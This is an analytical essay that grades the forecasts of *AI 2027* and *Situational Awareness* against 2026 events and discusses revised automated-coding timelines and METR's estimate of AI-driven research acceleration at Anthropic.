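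As of April 2026, an independent tracker of 53 predictions from *AI 2027* listed 27 as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track, four as behind, 13 as "emerging" (showing partial signs), and nine as not yet testable. The success rate depends heavily on which predictions are counted. It is 51% for all predictions, 61% for the 44 testable ones, and 87% for the 31 with a clear verdict.

The tracker's maintainer also thought that risks were arriving before the capabilities that should produce them. Most of the predicted capabilities came late, while most of the predicted developments in safety, security and government came early. The main example was Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of zero-days about a year before the story's Agent-2. But finding zero-days is itself a capability, so the example seems to show that hacking advanced faster than some other skills, a simpler claim that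 fits the test results.

FutureSearch, a forecasting company whose staff had contributed a more conservative forecast to *AI 2027*, published its retrospective the same month. It compared passages from the story with events and found an "unnerving number of parallels", including the Pentagon's contracts with AI companies, the hacking skill of Mythos Preview and Anthropic's decision to restrict the model. It also noted that China had been largely absent from the news it reviewed. Despite the parallels, FutureSearch moved its forecast for a superhuman coder only one year earlier, from 2032 to 2031.

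A scorecard from mid-2026, two years after *Situational Awareness* came out, covered eight of its predictions. It listed three as on track: AI outperforming college graduates at knowledge work, the growth of effective compute, and the rise in investment. It listed Aschenbrenner's expectation that freely available models would fall behind as wrong, because Chinese open models were only three to six months behind the best private ones. The predictions of AGI by 2027 and a government AGI project were still open, and it was too early to grade those of an intelligence explosion and superintelligence.

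One commenter agreed that this was a miss but not a clear one, because the best models were still private. The grade depends on what Aschenbrenner meant by falling behind. To limit this kind of argument, the scorecard lists in advance what would change a verdict. For example, the grade on open models would return to "open" if their lag exceeded about 18 months for two generations in a row. The *AI 2027* tracker also lists what would change the status of each prediction.

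None of the eight verdicts covers espionage, even though Aschenbrenner had predicted that AGI breakthroughs would leak to China by that same June. The omission is understandable, because nobody outside the labs and intelligence agencies could have graded the claim.

### Finding matches after the fact

A long story has many chances to match real events by coincidence. Suppose it contains 50 loosely worded statements, each with a 20% chance of resembling some event in a given year even if the story is wrong about how AI develops. A reader looking for matches would find about ten. To judge whether ten is impressive, the reader would need to list the statements beforehand and count the failures too.

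FutureSearch quotes a sentence in which the Department of Defense starts hiring OpenBrain for cyber work and labels it "Early 2026", but the story places it in late 2026. FutureSearch matches this forecast to a real $200 million Pentagon contract with Anthropic from July 2025. With the correct label, the forecast put the event more than a year too late, rather than about six months.

In February 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. FutureSearch compares this with a line about May 2027 in which OpenBrain sidelines or fires "AI safety sympathizers". But in the story the government draws closer to the leading lab, while here it was cutting a lab off. If both the contract and the designation support the forecast, it is hard to see what Pentagon action would have counted against it. FutureSearch does say that OpenAI, which expanded its own Pentagon contract, behaved more like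 the company in the story.

Whether a match counts as early or late also depends on which sentence the grader picks. The tracker bases its "year early" on a passage in *AI 2027* where thousands of copies of Agent-2 look for weaknesses, though the scenario never mentions thousands of zero-days. FutureSearch instead quotes a line that describes Agent-1's hacking ability in late 2025 as a by-product of learning to code. By that line, Mythos Preview was several months late.

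FutureSearch admits that nobody can measure how many details of a story were right or how close they came. Its own revision was small, which suggests that it gave the parallels limited weight.

### The case for grading a story anyway

The strongest argument for these gradings is that the numerical predictions were fixed before the results came in. Kokotajlo describes the method as writing down a detailed course of events, waiting, checking whether reality is roughly following it, and then adjusting the dates to match the actual pace. A forecast can fail this check. If AI had progressed at a tenth of the story's pace, the team would have had to move their dates back by many years.

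A forecast can also be compared with what other people expected at the time. The story was too optimistic about SWE-bench, but so were the respondents to a 2025 survey of forecasters, who predicted a score of 88% by the end of that year. The actual score was 81%. On Cybench, Dean's forecast was far closer to the result than the same survey's median. A participant in the October 2025 discussion wished that someone had published an equally detailed slower scenario, because it is hard to judge a forecast without another to compare it with.

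By the time of publication, the story was faster than its authors' median forecasts, though close to the year most of them thought most likely, as Lifland told a reader who found that this made grading awkward. The August update has AI automating coding in mid-2027 if progress runs at 75% of the story's pace. That would be behind the story but well ahead of Lifland's April 2025 median of 2030, which was for a slightly harder milestone.

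These points support using the story to measure the speed of AI progress. They don't help much in judging the theft forecast, because the theft either happens or doesn't and depends on decisions in Beijing. A single speed also hides differences between fields. If everything in the story happened at 75% of the forecast pace, the theft would come in about September 2027 and the first superhuman hacker in mid-2028, yet hacking scores have been running ahead of the forecast.

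### Changing dates for automated coding

The team has revised its own forecasts four times since publication. Lifland's 2025 figure is for a superhuman coder, and the figures for January to August 2026 are for an automated coder, a similar but somewhat weaker milestone.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 (for AGI) | 2030 |
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
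| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | About mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier than in April | Slightly earlier than in April |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 |

The forecast dates in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved by about a year and a half in three months. According to FutureSearch, the main reasons were that the length of coding tasks AI could complete had been doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5, and that Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed Kokotajlo.

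In August the team added a simpler method that shows how sensitive these dates are. It starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. Kokotajlo put this at 2, assumed that the part above 1 doubles every five months, and set the uplift for an automated coder at 20. The part above 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. A doubling time of 3.5 months, the team's adjusted reading of Anthropic's staff surveys, gives November 2027.

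Two other methods, based on the length of coding tasks and on company revenue, gave similar dates, and so did the grading of *AI 2027*. This agreement made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident, but it is weak evidence because he chose the inputs to all three models himself. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that it may have favoured inputs that confirmed its existing views, though it tried to choose them before looking at the results.

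The largest revision came on 10 November, after METR's assessment. Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Lifland and colleagues now all expect one in 2027. An AI that can replace the best human researchers should also be able to automate coding.

These newer forecasts will be harder to grade than the story because, since August, they have described what would happen if companies went as fast as technically possible. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged AI companies to slow down (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). If companies did so and the forecast date passed, the forecast would be neither right nor wrong.

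### Is AI speeding up AI research on schedule?

Dean's 2027 hacking dates depend on his research multiplier. He expected it to reach 2 in December 2026, meaning that OpenBrain's algorithms would improve twice as fast as without AI.

METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

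The public estimate comes mainly from an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

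Outsiders can't check that guess, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The public data also allow other readings. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's graph and found that a one-off jump with the first Mythos model, followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate, fits quite well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the released models alone could support a single jump, but thinks the unreleased ones rule it out.

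Anthropic's numbers are close to METR's. In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI was not yet making its research twice as fast. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of that report put the central estimate of the speedup just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

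It would be easy to set METR's 2 beside Dean's 2 and conclude that the forecast was exactly right, about two months early. But the two numbers measure different things:

- METR measured the growth of models' overall abilities, which come from both better algorithms and more computing power. Dean's multiplier covers algorithms only.
- METR compared Anthropic with its own past, when AI was already helping a little. Dean compared a company with an imaginary version of itself that has no AI help.
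- METR's figure includes acceleration from every cause, while Dean's includes only what AI contributes.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why the first difference matters. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithmic progress has to speed up by more than a factor of two for overall progress to double. She estimates the required factor at 2.5 to 3.

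A rough conversion of METR's results to Dean's scale assumes that AI causes 80% of the acceleration and that algorithms used to provide half of all progress, as Aschenbrenner estimated. Removing the other causes of acceleration reduces METR's 1.9 to 1.72. If the half of progress that doesn't come from algorithms continues at its old speed, the algorithmic half must run 2.4 times as fast to reach 1.72.

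| Overall speed-up | Part due to AI | Implied speed-up of algorithms | When Dean's forecast reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 (all companies' models) | 1.3 | 1.6 | July 2026 |
| 1.5 (low end of METR's interval) | 1.4 | 1.8 | September 2026 |
| 1.9 (METR's central figure) | 1.7 | 2.4 | January 2027 |
| 2.8 (high end of METR's interval) | 2.4 | 3.9 | March 2027 |

METR's data run to October 2026, so by its central figure Anthropic is about three months ahead of Dean's forecast, with a full range from three months behind to five months ahead. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI-driven acceleration is five months ahead of the story. By either estimate, Dean did better than some specialists. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz.

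Staff productivity, a third measure, gives much larger numbers because faster researchers still have to wait for computing power. In the simple model Cotra uses, labour and computing power matter equally, and researchers must work four times as fast for algorithms to improve twice as fast. Allowing for ideas that get harder to find, she estimates that Anthropic's researchers now work about ten times as fast as they would without AI. Staff have informally reported working about 12 times as fast.

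METR's assessment therefore supports the starting point of Dean's 2027 forecast. It is much weaker evidence for the next steps, in which the multiplier reaches 5 in April and 25 in August. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts that AI will probably automate AI research sooner than he had thought. He is less sure that progress will then keep accelerating. A twofold speed-up without a shortage of computing power rules out the view that such shortages would prevent any large speed-up. But he had always thought it more plausible that shortages would appear later, when AI researchers have far more ideas than chips to test them on.
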